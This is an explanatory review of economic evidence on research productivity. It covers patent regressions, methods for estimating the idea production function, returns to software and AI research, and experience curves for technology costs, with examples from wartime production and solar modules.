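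The same regressions include an effect for each five-year period, which captures changes in patenting common to all firms at a given level of research. Fort and colleagues find a significant long-run decline in these effects in only 2 of 18 versions of the regression. They describe 15 as flat, rising or mixed, which leaves one unclassified.

One of the two declines is in patents at a given level of research spending. This is the most direct version of the test, and it deserves more weight than versions that measure effort by total payroll or include listed firms already covered by the other data. In the paper's simulation, patents grew much more slowly than expected from research spending alone, but citations did not.

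The period effects are also hard to interpret because the elasticity changes at the same time. A period effect describes a firm with a research stock of one unit, which is probably far smaller than any real research program. The period effect for research spending is negative, but if the stock is in dollars, the appendix figures imply that predicted patents from the same amount of research fell for firms with less than about $1 million of accumulated research and rose for larger ones.

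When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. The figure was already 4.7 in 1982–1987, so the link looks steady rather than rising after the first period.

Fort and colleagues use a similar regression to break down the sales growth of patenting firms. Growth in patents predicts about 27 percent of that growth between 1977 and 2017. From 2007 to 2012, patent growth predicted a gain of 2 points, but employment and other factors predicted a loss of 8, so sales fell.

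One possible cause is that firms now benefit less from each other's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better at excluding rivals. Another is that the data leave out sales by establishments abroad, as do the manufacturing censuses that Bloom and colleagues used.

### Whether a patent is a proportional improvement

Bloom and colleagues count a fixed percentage improvement as one idea. If every patent raised productivity by the same percentage, patents per researcher would equal research productivity, and the rise in patents per researcher in the Census data would contradict their result. But patents matched to American firms roughly quadrupled between the first and last periods, while productivity growth did not. Either the average patent now adds a smaller percentage to productivity, or other forces have offset most of the gains.

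If each patent instead adds one unit to a growing stock, the evidence is compatible with diminishing returns. If the stock of patents doubled while patents per research dollar rose 1.5-fold, each dollar would produce 0.75 times as much percentage growth in the stock as before. With λ = 1, this implies a β of about 0.4. If the stock tripled with the same 1.5-fold rise, β would be about 0.6.

The steady link between patents and sales per worker has the same limitation. Sales per worker respond by a constant amount to a given percentage growth in the patent stock, so each new patent has a smaller effect as the stock grows. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that extra research can raise the yearly number of patents without raising the growth rate of the patent stock.

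Their criticism of Bloom and colleagues is more convincing about causes. An economist who chooses a different β for each field or period can match any history of research and growth, so a fall in growth per researcher could also come from weaker competition, regulation or slower diffusion of ideas.

### Changes in what firms patent

Patent law also changed in ways that could make research look more productive. Arora et al. (2008) describe how patents expanded to cover software, life forms and business methods, while patent holders won more lawsuits and larger damages. Hall and Ziedonis (2001) discuss the effects of a new "pro-patent" court and cite evidence that research spending alone could not explain the surge in American patenting during the 1980s. But they cite surveys in which firms in most industries did not report relying more on patents to profit from research.

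Period effects keep changes that affect all firms equally out of the estimated elasticities, but not out of the trend in patents for a given amount of research. If the number of patentable ideas fell by a third while the share that firms patented rose by half, that trend would be flat. Changes that mainly benefited firms with growing research programs could also raise the estimated elasticities.

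Citation and breakthrough counts help filter out minor patents, but they also depend on patenting habits. A patent tends to receive more citations when later patents are more numerous or cite more earlier work. Textual novelty may favor new fields such as software, whose vocabulary differs from that of older technologies. Breakthroughs per research dollar rose and then fell sharply around the computer and internet boom, so comparing only the first and last periods misses a large recent decline.

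Such choices can change results substantially, as a dispute over another citation measure shows. A 2023 study by Park, Leahey and Funk found that patents had become much less disruptive, meaning that later patents citing them increasingly cited their predecessors too. In *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2026) restored citations to pre-1976 patents, which the original study had left out. With these included, the average score fell from 0.09 to 0.05 between 1980 and 2010, rather than from 0.39 to 0.05, so the omission explained 88 percent of the original decline. Fort and colleagues use later citations to each patent, so this error does not affect their measure.

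Unpatented ideas are a larger gap in patent counts. Griliches judged that patented inventions probably account for at most a quarter of productivity growth. Ideas that firms keep secret or cannot patent could become harder to find even if patentable ideas do not.

The study also has no experiment or other outside source of variation in research spending. A promising discovery can lead a firm both to file patents and to spend more on developing them, which would make extra research look more productive than it is. Fort and colleagues reply that this bias would have to grow over time to explain the rising elasticity. It could have grown if firms increasingly expanded their patent departments and laboratories together. More accurate records of research spending could also raise the estimate, because errors in the older records would have pushed it down.

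### What more researchers would achieve

The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies the disagreement to AI. If the main constraint is lower gains per researcher, as Bloom and colleagues believe, a large supply of AI researchers could overcome it. If the main constraint is turning ideas into growth, more researchers may produce many more ideas without much faster growth. An essay in Asterisk similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

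In the estimates from Fort and colleagues, multiplying the elasticity of patents with respect to research, 0.48, by the latest link from patents to sales per worker, 0.37, gives a total response of about 0.18. If both links are causal, a firm that permanently doubles its research would eventually have 39 percent more patents and about 13 percent higher sales per worker than otherwise. The estimates do not imply that doubling research would permanently double growth. The regression that uses total sales and holds employment growth constant has a much weaker link, 0.06, which reduces the eventual gain to about 2 percent.

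These gains exclude benefits to other firms, so they are not estimates of the returns ratio for the whole economy. The total gain from extra research could be much larger if ideas still spread widely. If large firms increasingly block rivals from using their ideas, policies that help knowledge spread or help new firms enter the market could increase the gain from each researcher. Under the explanation Bloom and colleagues favor, such policies could raise the level of productivity, but sustaining its growth would still require more and more research.

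## Statistical estimates and their margins of error

The ratios of growth rates used so far come without a margin of error. Economists can get one by fitting the idea production function to a series of observations. If the data vary enough, the fit also estimates β and λ separately. Erdil and colleagues compare four methods and try them on US productivity, a chess program and four other kinds of software.

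### Four ways to fit the function

The methods start from the same equation, which comes from integrating the function between two dates:

A₂^β − A₁^β = β × θ × (total of S^λ over the period)

A₁ and A₂ are the technology levels at the start and end of a period. Each period supplies one equation in three unknowns (β, λ and θ), so an economist needs at least three periods to estimate them, and more if progress is partly random.

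| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of growth rates | Average growth of A and S | Growth far from steady, especially when λ is small |
| Log-linear regression | Frequent data in which A always rises | Periods in which A stays flat or falls |
| Maximum likelihood | Frequent data and a model of random fluctuations | A wrong model of the fluctuations |
| Bayesian fitting | A starting range for each parameter and as little as one growth rate | Scarce data, which leave the starting ranges with too much influence |

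The regression method takes logarithms of both sides of the function:

log(growth of A) = log θ − β × log A + λ × log S + error

β and λ are now two slopes, which any statistics program can estimate. But a negative growth rate has no logarithm, and US TFP fell between 1976 and 1983. Averaging over longer periods removes the negative values, but it also leaves fewer observations and hides changes in effort within each period.

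Maximum likelihood avoids this problem. It finds the parameter values that make the observed history most probable. To use it, an economist has to specify how luck enters research. In one version, every unit of research has its own luck, so good and bad luck partly cancel out in a large field. In another, all research done at the same moment shares the same luck. Erdil and colleagues find that this choice substantially changes the estimates of β, λ and r, but the margins of error assume that the choice was right.

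Bayesian fitting begins with a range of plausible values for each parameter, called a prior, and narrows it using the data. It works even with fewer observations than unknowns, but then nobody can test whether the function fits.

Erdil and colleagues also criticize how Bloom and colleagues calculate β from the fall in research productivity. The calculation is exact only when it uses growth rates at two moments. Those rates are too noisy to use, so Bloom and colleagues average growth over longer periods, during which A changes.

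Suppose effort is constant and a technology grows 12 percent a year in one decade and 6 percent in the next. The exact equation gives a β of 0.80. An approximate method, dividing the fall in research productivity by the growth of A, gives 0.58 if that growth is measured from the start of the first decade to the start of the second, and 0.77 if it is measured from the middle of the first to the middle of the second.

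Erdil and colleagues put the error at a few percent for the US economy, where A grows slowly and the data cover many decades. They accept that the method worked well where Bloom and colleagues used it, but they advise against it because anyone with enough data to use it could use the exact equation instead.

### US productivity from 1948 to 2014

For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues use yearly data from Bloom and colleagues. From 1948 to 2014, TFP grew 1.41 percent a year and research effort grew 5.15 percent a year, so the ratio of growth rates gives an r of 0.27. The table shows the maximum likelihood estimates. Its last column gives an approximate 95 percent range, which is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors.

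| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 5.42 | 2.51 | 0.5 to 10.3 |
| λ | 1.33 | 0.82 | −0.3 to 2.9 |
| r, assuming λ is above zero | 0.25 | 0.056 | 0.14 to 0.36 |

With λ set to 1, the range for r corresponds to a β between about 2.8 and 7.1. The estimate of 3.1 from Bloom and colleagues is near the bottom of this range.

The ranges for β and λ are so wide because technology and research effort rose together in the United States, with a correlation of 0.974. An economist would want years in which technology had advanced but effort had not to measure β, and years in which effort jumped while technology stayed at about the same level to measure λ. The United States had few of either.

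Statisticians call this problem collinearity. As a rule of thumb, it multiplies the effective number of observations by 1 − correlation². Here that factor is about 0.05, so 67 yearly observations provide about as much information about β and λ separately as three or four uncorrelated ones. At the same correlation, it would take about 1,300 years of data to match 67 uncorrelated observations.

The ratio r doesn't have this problem. At the average growth rates, the function predicts steady progress whenever β is 3.65 times λ. A λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.8 therefore has the same r, and fits steady growth as well, as a λ of 1 with a β of 3.7 or a λ of 2 with a β of 7.3. Only departures from steady growth could show which pair is right, and in the US data these are hard to tell apart from ordinary fluctuations in TFP.

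### What it means that λ could be zero

The same line of equally good pairs passes through λ = 0 and β = 0. At that point, TFP grows at a constant rate for reasons unrelated to research effort, and r is zero divided by zero. The precise estimate of r therefore depends on assuming that research effort affects TFP. Without that assumption, the standard error of r rises from 0.056 to 17.4, and in theory it is infinite.

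Erdil and colleagues tested whether they could rule out a λ of zero. Allowing λ to differ from zero improved the model's fit, but if λ were zero, chance would produce an improvement at least that large about 13 percent of the time, well above the usual 5 percent cutoff. They also refitted the model to 100 simulated variations of the data, and λ was negative in six. They conclude that the US data alone provide only weak evidence that this measure of research effort influenced productivity.

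The data cannot rule out a λ of 1 either, so this result doesn't show that research had no effect. If λ were 1, a study with a standard error of 0.82 would still fail to reject zero about three times out of four. Erdil and colleagues also think the result strengthens the complaint by Guzey and his coauthors that Bloom and colleagues chose a poor measure of effort. But the data contain so little usable information that even a perfect measure might well have failed the test.

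The result does show that the case for a large β in the US economy needs support from outside the national data. If research drives productivity, the estimate of r can be trusted and implies that ideas are getting harder to find, but these two series offer little evidence that it does. Better evidence that research matters comes from comparisons between firms and between diseases, such as the link between new ideas about a cancer and later survival.

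### Averages across many studies

Another way to reduce the uncertainty is to combine many studies in a meta-analysis. *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) does this for the exponent φ, which measures the effect of existing knowledge on the production of new knowledge and equals 1 − β. The average φ is below one but close to it, so β is positive but small, far below 3.1 or 5.42.

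Estimates of φ tend to be higher in studies that account for foreign research, and lower in studies that cover only rich economies, use regional data, or measure knowledge by something other than the stock of patents.

For λ, Erdil and colleagues cite a second meta-analysis by the same economists, published in 2020, with an average of about 0.2. At that value, doubling research would raise the flow of new ideas by only 15 percent. The economists also found some evidence of publication bias, journals' preference for statistically significant results, which usually inflates an average. Individual estimates vary widely, from 0.10 to 0.85 among the studies of countries that Besiroglu and colleagues list.

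Dividing one average by the other would not give a reliable r, because the two averages come from different sets of studies and because φ is only known to be "close to one". That could mean a φ of 0.9, which makes β 0.1 and r 2, or a φ of 0.8, which makes β 0.2 and r 1.

Collinearity may also push estimates of φ toward one. When knowledge grows steadily, the number of new ideas each year is a constant fraction of the existing stock. If a study measures research effort badly, its regression will produce a low estimate of λ and attribute most of the growth in new ideas to the stock. The estimate of φ will then be near one even if ideas are getting harder to find.

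Many of these studies also count patents, and a β for the stock of patents may differ from a β for TFP. The meta-analyses are therefore better evidence that λ is below 1 than that β is close to zero.

### A chess program with unusually good data

Software research has become a test case because AI systems may soon do much of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* why an r of 1 is an important threshold in that case. If AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run, S grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

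The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Erdil and colleagues measure A by how much less computing power a newer version needs to play as well as an older one. They calculate this from Elo ratings, the standard scale of chess strength, counting a gain of about 99 points as a doubling of efficiency. They measure effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's testing platform.

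Effort and efficiency were much less correlated in the Stockfish data than in the US data, so the fit could separate the two parameters. Based on 255 observations of efficiency, the estimates are 0.48 for β (standard error 0.07) and 0.39 for λ (standard error 0.08). The estimate of r is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15 and an approximate range of 0.53 to 1.12. Because that range includes 1, the data do not show whether automated research on Stockfish would speed up.

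The ratio of growth rates is also most misleading for Stockfish. Its efficiency grew 55 percent a year and the number of tests grew 23 percent, which would put r at 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.825. At the fitted value, effort growth of 23 percent a year could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent. In the fitted model, most of the 55 percent is therefore early progress that would not last.

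For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues could reject a λ of zero. They also fitted the model to the first 80 percent of the data and used it to predict the rest. The observed results were about 16 times as probable with a free λ as with λ set to zero. That is fairly modest support, and they caution that a different model could overturn it. They put the largest jump, when Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, in the first part of the data because the comparison would otherwise have depended mostly on how well each model predicted that jump.

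The low λ also measures only the effect of more testing. Doubling the number of tests raises the rate of progress by 31 percent, but doubling the number of people who propose changes could have a different effect.

### Software fields with a single growth rate

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over a long period. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject and used Bayesian fitting. The ranges in the table cover the middle 90 percent of the resulting probability distribution.

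| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Estimated r | Range | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

Reinforcement learning trains programs by trial and error, and the figure measures how little experience they need. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under a set of constraints.

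The prior allowed r to be anywhere from 0.03 to 37.5, so one growth rate narrowed the range a great deal. But the prior still affects the results. Erdil and colleagues note that when progress is slower than the model predicts from the prior, the model accounts for part of the shortfall with diminishing returns, which lowers the estimate of r.

The individual parameters remain almost unknown. For computer vision, the range is 0.22 to 4.05 for β and 0.29 to 6.02 for λ.

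The high value for SAT solvers deserves the least trust, although its range is the only one entirely above 1. Erdil and colleagues inferred that algorithmic efficiency had doubled every two years from a study that found better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and from their own assumption that hardware efficiency had doubled every two years. If algorithmic efficiency had instead doubled every four years, the ratio of growth rates would fall from 4.17 to about 2.1.

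*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this work as the most detailed study yet of returns to software research, but considers the evidence on accelerating growth inconclusive. *GATE* takes an r of about 1.25 from the same work. It uses a λ of 0.4, the same as for chips, which gives a β of 0.32, and the model allows for an error of roughly a factor of ten.

### Language models

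In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) extend the method to language models. Using published papers to measure effort, they estimate an r of 1.89, with a 90 percent range of 1.07 to 3.21. Their estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09.

Papers are a rough measure of effort in this field because language models also use ideas from other areas. Residual connections, for example, are a design feature inspired largely by work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold and computing spending about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold. They gave computing two thirds of the weight, which is their estimate of its share of research spending, and got an r of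 about 0.96. This is half the estimate based on papers, and it is below the threshold rather than above it.

The second measure leaves out research at universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the growth of effort and raise r. Chan and colleagues describe another error, which would make r too high. Some algorithms, including the transformer architecture behind today's language models, help much more when computing power is plentiful. Estimates from a period when computing power grew rapidly may therefore attribute gains to software research that depended on more computing power.

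An r above 1 would not guarantee acceleration if experiments need computing power that stays scarce. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing has two thirds of the weight and its supply is fixed, r must be divided by three. This reduces the estimate of 1.89 to 0.63, and their other estimates also fall below 1.

How easily AI researchers could replace scarce computing power is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their main model, labor and computing power easily replace each other. A second model, fitted to the same data, assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems. In that model, labor can hardly replace computing power at all.

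*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) measures output mainly by the computing power needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a science test. This is closer than training efficiency to the number of AI researchers a company could run. Combining this measure with three estimates based on training gives efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold, so r is 1.07, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52.

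That range reflects disagreement between sources more than random variation in one data set. Tadepalli assumes that efficiency grows between 1.5-fold and 7.5-fold a year, but that staff grows only between 1.9-fold and 3.2-fold. Measuring efficiency better would therefore narrow the range more than counting staff better. Using only the estimate based on running models would raise r to about 1.4.

The speed of any acceleration depends on λ and β, but none of these studies measures the two separately with any precision. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates from Ho and Whitfill's three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Under full automation, each doubling of software efficiency would then raise the growth rate by 31 percent. If λ were 0.4 and r stayed the same, β would be 0.29 and the increase would be only 8 percent.

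The margins of error also leave out the possibility that the function is wrong. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists developed it for economies whose research and productivity grow a few percent a year. It puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, which implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version that limits parallel research, but it is harder to estimate.

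### Using outside changes in research

Even a precise estimate can be wrong if research effort responds to progress. The estimate of λ comes out too high when money goes to fields that look promising, and too low when companies spend more because progress has become difficult, as chip firms did.

The usual remedy is an instrument, something that changes research effort but does not otherwise affect progress. An unexpected research grant might qualify if the funder did not choose the field for its prospects. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument for Stockfish but found none that was both convincing and backed by enough data. Ando and colleagues used tax credits as an instrument in their study of American manufacturers. In the 2020 meta-analysis, studies with instruments tended to find a higher λ, which suggests that ordinary regressions may understate it.

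Ho and Whitfill propose experiments for AI research. A company could randomly assign its researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they improve the software. It could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. But only organizations that can afford the largest training runs could do the second test at full scale. Ho and Whitfill also doubt that experiments alone would settle the question.

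Most such designs would measure something closer to λ than to β, because they compare groups that do different amounts of research at the same level of technology. They could still help to estimate β, which equals λ divided by r. If r for the US economy is 0.25, a λ of 0.5 would imply a β of 2, and a λ of 1 a β of 4. The outside change would have to affect a whole field, though, because an experiment on one laboratory would miss duplication between rivals and overstate both λ and β.

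## Experience curves and research-effort models of falling costs

Economists who estimate β usually attribute a technology's entire improvement to research. Engineers and energy analysts more often attribute falling costs to production, saying that the more units an industry has made, the more cheaply it can make the next one. To the extent that the engineers and analysts are right, estimates such as the returns ratio of about 5 for chips include progress that came from production rather than research.

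### The experience curve

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, trace this account to Theodore Wright. In 1936, Wright proposed that cost falls as a power of cumulative production, the total number of units made so far:

cost = a × cumulative production^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how fast costs fall. Analysts usually convert b into a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles:

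learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

If b is 0.32, then 2^(−0.32) is 0.80 and the learning rate is 20 percent. A product that costs $100 after its makers have produced 1,000 units will cost $80 after 2,000, $64 after 4,000 and $11 after a million. Ford's Model T followed such a curve quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

Progress along the curve slows if yearly production stays constant, because each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If A is the number of units a dollar buys, the same curve can be rewritten as:

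growth of A = constant × A^(−1/b) × yearly production

The experience curve is the idea production function with λ = 1, β = 1/b, where b is the curve's exponent, and production in place of research effort. A learning rate of 20 percent corresponds to a β of 3.1, which equals the estimate for the US economy only by coincidence. Both models have diminishing returns, but they differ in what counts as effort.

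Forecasters still rely on the experience curve. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses it to estimate how much cheaper magnets and lasers would become with repeated manufacture. It treats learning as one source of uncertainty in the total cost, which seems sensible because nobody has mass-produced fusion power plants. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) draws lessons for cost forecasting from water electrolysis, a way of making hydrogen.

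### Why three different curves fit the same data

Suppose a product's cost falls 6.4 percent a year while cumulative production grows 20 percent and research effort grows 4 percent, all compounded continuously. Three curves then fit the data perfectly.

| Explanation | Curve | Value that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Time | cost = constant × e^(−m × years) | m = 0.064 |
| Production | cost = constant × cumulative production^(−b) | b = 6.4/20 = 0.32 |
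| Research | cost = constant × research effort^(−r) | r = 6.4/4 = 1.6 |

The time curve is a generalized version of Moore's law, in which progress occurs at a fixed rate regardless of what anyone does. The research curve is the idea production function in steady growth, with r as the returns ratio. More years of the same steady growth would not help distinguish the curves, for the same reason that β and λ cannot be estimated separately under steady growth.

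Sahal pointed out in 1979 that exponential growth in production and an exponential fall in cost together produce an experience curve. In his formula, the curve's exponent, b, is the rate of cost decline divided by the growth rate of cumulative production. The formula works well in practice. In the data from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), the price of solar modules fell 12.1 percent a year while cumulative production grew 31.8 percent. The ratio is 0.38, which matches the direct estimate of b. For transistors, the ratio is 0.86 and the direct estimate is 0.85.

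The formula also shows how an experience curve can overstate the effect of experience. For milk, where the data track performance instead of cost, the estimated b is 2.6, which implies a learning rate of 83 percent. But cumulative production grew only 0.7 percent a year, so it did not double in 78 years. Dairy farming probably improved mostly for other reasons, and the estimate of b is high because it includes those gains.

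Erratic production helps less than one might expect, because cumulative production smooths out the fluctuations. For magnesium, the yearly growth rate of production had a standard deviation of 63 percentage points, compared with 21 for cumulative production.

To tell the explanations apart, economists need periods in which production, research and time don't move together. In the example above, suppose growth in cumulative production dropped to 10 percent a year while research effort kept growing 4 percent. Costs would then fall only 3.2 percent a year under the experience curve, but still 6.4 percent under either of the other two explanations. If research effort stopped growing instead, the fall in costs would slow only under the research curve.

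### Forecasting tests on many technologies

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each formula to the data before a given year, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with actual costs. The formulas included the time and experience curves and one based on yearly production, which would capture savings from operating on a larger scale.

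The experience curve gave the most accurate forecasts, but the time curve was nearly as accurate. Across 37,745 forecast errors, the typical error grew at a similar rate for every formula compared. Under the study's error model, a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty.

The formula based only on yearly production gave worse short-term forecasts than the others, which suggests that past production matters as well as current scale. Nagy and colleagues dropped a formula that combined time with cumulative production because it forecast badly despite fitting past data well, as often happens when two explanatory variables move together.

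Lafond and colleagues compared experience curve and time curve forecasts for 51 technologies, using changes in cost and five years of data for each forecast. The experience curve did only slightly better, even though they gave it actual production figures for the forecast years. An earlier study by Alberth had found the experience curve far better. Most of Lafond and colleagues' data come from published experience curve studies, so the sample may favor products that the curve fits.

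None of the formulas in these tests included research spending, so the tests compare only production with time. Nagy and colleagues also acknowledge that the experience curve can be clearly distinguished from the time curve only for products whose production grew unevenly, and the tests cover too few of these.

Some other evidence counts against production as the main cause. Lafond and colleagues cite Funk and Magee, who found large improvements in technologies that had hardly entered production. They also cite work by Magee and others on fields where costs fell exponentially even though the number of patents per year did not grow exponentially. Since patents measure research more closely than they measure production, this result also counts against research as the main cause, unless those fields benefited from discoveries made elsewhere.

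### Nordhaus's case that learning rates are too high

The economist William Nordhaus considers it dangerous to build learning rates into models of energy and climate. In the summary of a National Academies workshop, he argues that estimates of these rates are inherently biased upward, because costs also fall for reasons unrelated to a product's own production, and lower prices then lead people to buy more, which raises production.

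Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out his model. "Outside" progress lowers cost at a constant rate, and demand grows partly by itself and partly because prices fall. With steady growth, a curve fitted only to production gives:

measured b = (outside progress + true b × outside demand growth) / (price response × outside progress + outside demand growth)

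The price response is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose producing more does not lower cost, so the true b is zero. Outside progress lowers cost by 4 percent a year, demand grows 6 percent a year by itself, and the price response is 1. Production then grows 10 percent a year and the measured b is 0.4, which implies a learning rate of 24 percent even though the true rate is zero. If the true b were 0.2, a learning rate of 13 percent, the measured b would be 0.52, a learning rate of 30 percent.

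In this formula, the exaggeration comes from leaving out outside progress. Without such progress, the measured b is correct however strongly buyers respond to price. With it, a stronger response lowers the measured b, because production grows faster for the same fall in cost. Correcting for the response of demand therefore does not necessarily reduce a learning rate. *Bending the learning curve* makes such a correction and concludes that the rate for solar panels should be higher than earlier estimates.

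Nordhaus also cited evidence that experience with one generation of a technology had no significant effect on the next. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite a similar result from Irwin and Klenow, who found that learning carried over between generations of memory chips in only two of seven cases. This is a serious problem for the view that production experience explains Moore's law, which spans many generations of chips. Experience with one design may make that design cheaper without helping anyone develop the next.

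### American production in the Second World War

The best test of whether higher production lowers costs comes from American weapons production in World War II. Defense spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. Military needs determined the orders and buyers cared little about cost, so falling costs were not the main reason production rose. Production also rose steeply, leveled off and then fell, which made its effect on costs easier to separate from the effect of time.

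Production of Ford's M-20 armored car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring. But the hours of labor per car kept falling, which suggests that the savings came from accumulated experience rather than the current scale of production.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used three datasets. The first has monthly labor hours per unit for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles. The second has an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, and the third has price indexes for War Department contracts. The table shows their estimates converted to learning rates.

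| Data | Learning rate from production alone | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the cost decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Production and outside progress contributed roughly equally to falling costs overall. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version, reaches the same conclusion. Adding the time trend lowered the learning rate in every data set, as Nordhaus's argument implies, but did not reduce it to zero.

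The result for labor hours is the most robust. When Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer let each category of contract have its own time trend, the effect of production on contract prices disappeared, though with a large margin of error. Their estimates also depend on how much of each product the country had made before the war. They calculate that only implausible assumptions about this earlier production would raise the time trend's share above about 70 percent.

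Studies of single products have questioned whether experience was the real cause of falling costs. Thompson found that much of the apparent learning in building Liberty cargo ships came from additional equipment. Mishina found that productivity at the Boeing plant that made the B-17 bomber stopped rising when production slowed, unlike at Ford.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also could not separate the effects of production and research on the same product, because they had no monthly research spending by product and military research was growing fast. If research on a weapon grew along with its production, the learning rate includes some of the effect of that research. If research grew steadily over time, the time trend includes it. Factories mostly built fixed designs during the war, so there was less room for research than with chips or solar panels, which manufacturers redesign continually.

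### Curves with both production and research

Energy economists have tried to measure the two causes together with a two-factor curve:

cost = a × cumulative production^(−b) × research stock^(−c)

The research stock is accumulated research spending, as in agricultural economists' models. The exponent c determines the "learning-by-research" rate, the percentage by which cost falls when the research stock doubles and production stays the same.

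*Technical Change Theory and Learning Curves* (Jamasb, 2007) estimated learning curves for electricity technologies at four stages of development. Learning-by-research rates were generally higher than learning-by-doing rates, which describe the effect of production on cost.

Research can lower cost more per doubling than production does and still cause less of the decline. Suppose b is 0.2 and c is 0.5, so that doubling production lowers cost by 13 percent and doubling the research stock lowers it by 29 percent. If production grows 30 percent a year and the research stock grows 8 percent, production lowers cost by 6 percent a year and research by 4 percent. An economist who left out production would attribute the whole 10 percent to research and estimate c at 1.25 instead of 0.5.

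Two-factor curves need data in which production and research grow unevenly, and such data are scarce for most energy technologies. Adding a time trend can change the results a lot. According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, Papineau found that adding one greatly reduced the apparent effect of production on the cost of renewable energy. Söderholm and Sundqvist found that when the curve included research, the trend mainly absorbed the effect of research.

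Production can also lead to research. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied a chemical company's products and found that cost was most closely related to production where the company had done research to improve the manufacturing process. They argued that a company expecting to make more of a product gains more from reducing its cost. A single-factor curve would attribute the savings from this research to production, while a two-factor curve would not show that expected production motivated the research.

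### Where the savings in solar modules came from

In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) examined changes in the product and the factory rather than comparing growth rates. The cost of a solar module fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. They wrote an equation for this cost that covered silicon, other materials, and items that depend on plant size, such as labor and electricity. They then calculated how much the change in each variable had saved.

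Module efficiency, the share of sunlight turned into electricity, rose from 8 to 13 percent between 1980 and 2001. Had nothing else changed, this would have cut the cost per watt by 38 percent. But materials also got cheaper, which left less cost for higher efficiency to reduce. To allow for this, Kavlak and colleagues multiplied the logarithm of the rise in efficiency by an average of the costs at the start and end of the period. This gives a saving of $5.96 per watt, 24 percent of the decline in cost per watt over those years.

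They then assigned each change to a broader cause. They classified changes that required a laboratory or experimental production line as research, gradual improvements from routine manufacturing as learning by doing, and savings from larger plants or bulk purchases as economies of scale.

| Change, 1980–2012 | Share of the cost decline | Assigned cause |
|---|---|---|
| Higher module efficiency | 23% | Research |
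| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 21% | Half research, half scale |
| Cheaper silicon | 16% | Outside causes until 2001, then scale |
| Less silicon per wafer | 14% | Research |
| Larger wafers | 11% | Research |
| Larger plants | 11% | Scale |
| Fewer faulty products | 7% | Learning by doing |

Research accounts for 59 percent of the decline, economies of scale for 22 percent and learning by doing for 7 percent. The remaining 12 percent is the net effect of outside causes, such as silicon expertise from the chip industry, and a small residual that raised costs.

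These shares are of the fall in dollars, most of which happened before 2001. The research parameters depend on percentage changes, and measured that way, about 40 percent of the decline came after 2001. Under the same assignments, research caused about 61 percent of the decline before 2001 and 43 percent after, when economies of scale contributed about as much. Weighting the periods by their percentage declines lowers research's overall share from 59 to about 54 percent.

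The method depends less on growth trends than an experience curve does, but it requires judgment about causes. Factory workers may have contributed to thinner and larger wafers, which would raise the share attributed to learning by doing. The results also depend on the cost equation. An earlier study by Nemet attributed 46 percent of the decline from 1980 to 2001 to larger plants, compared with 8 percent in this study.

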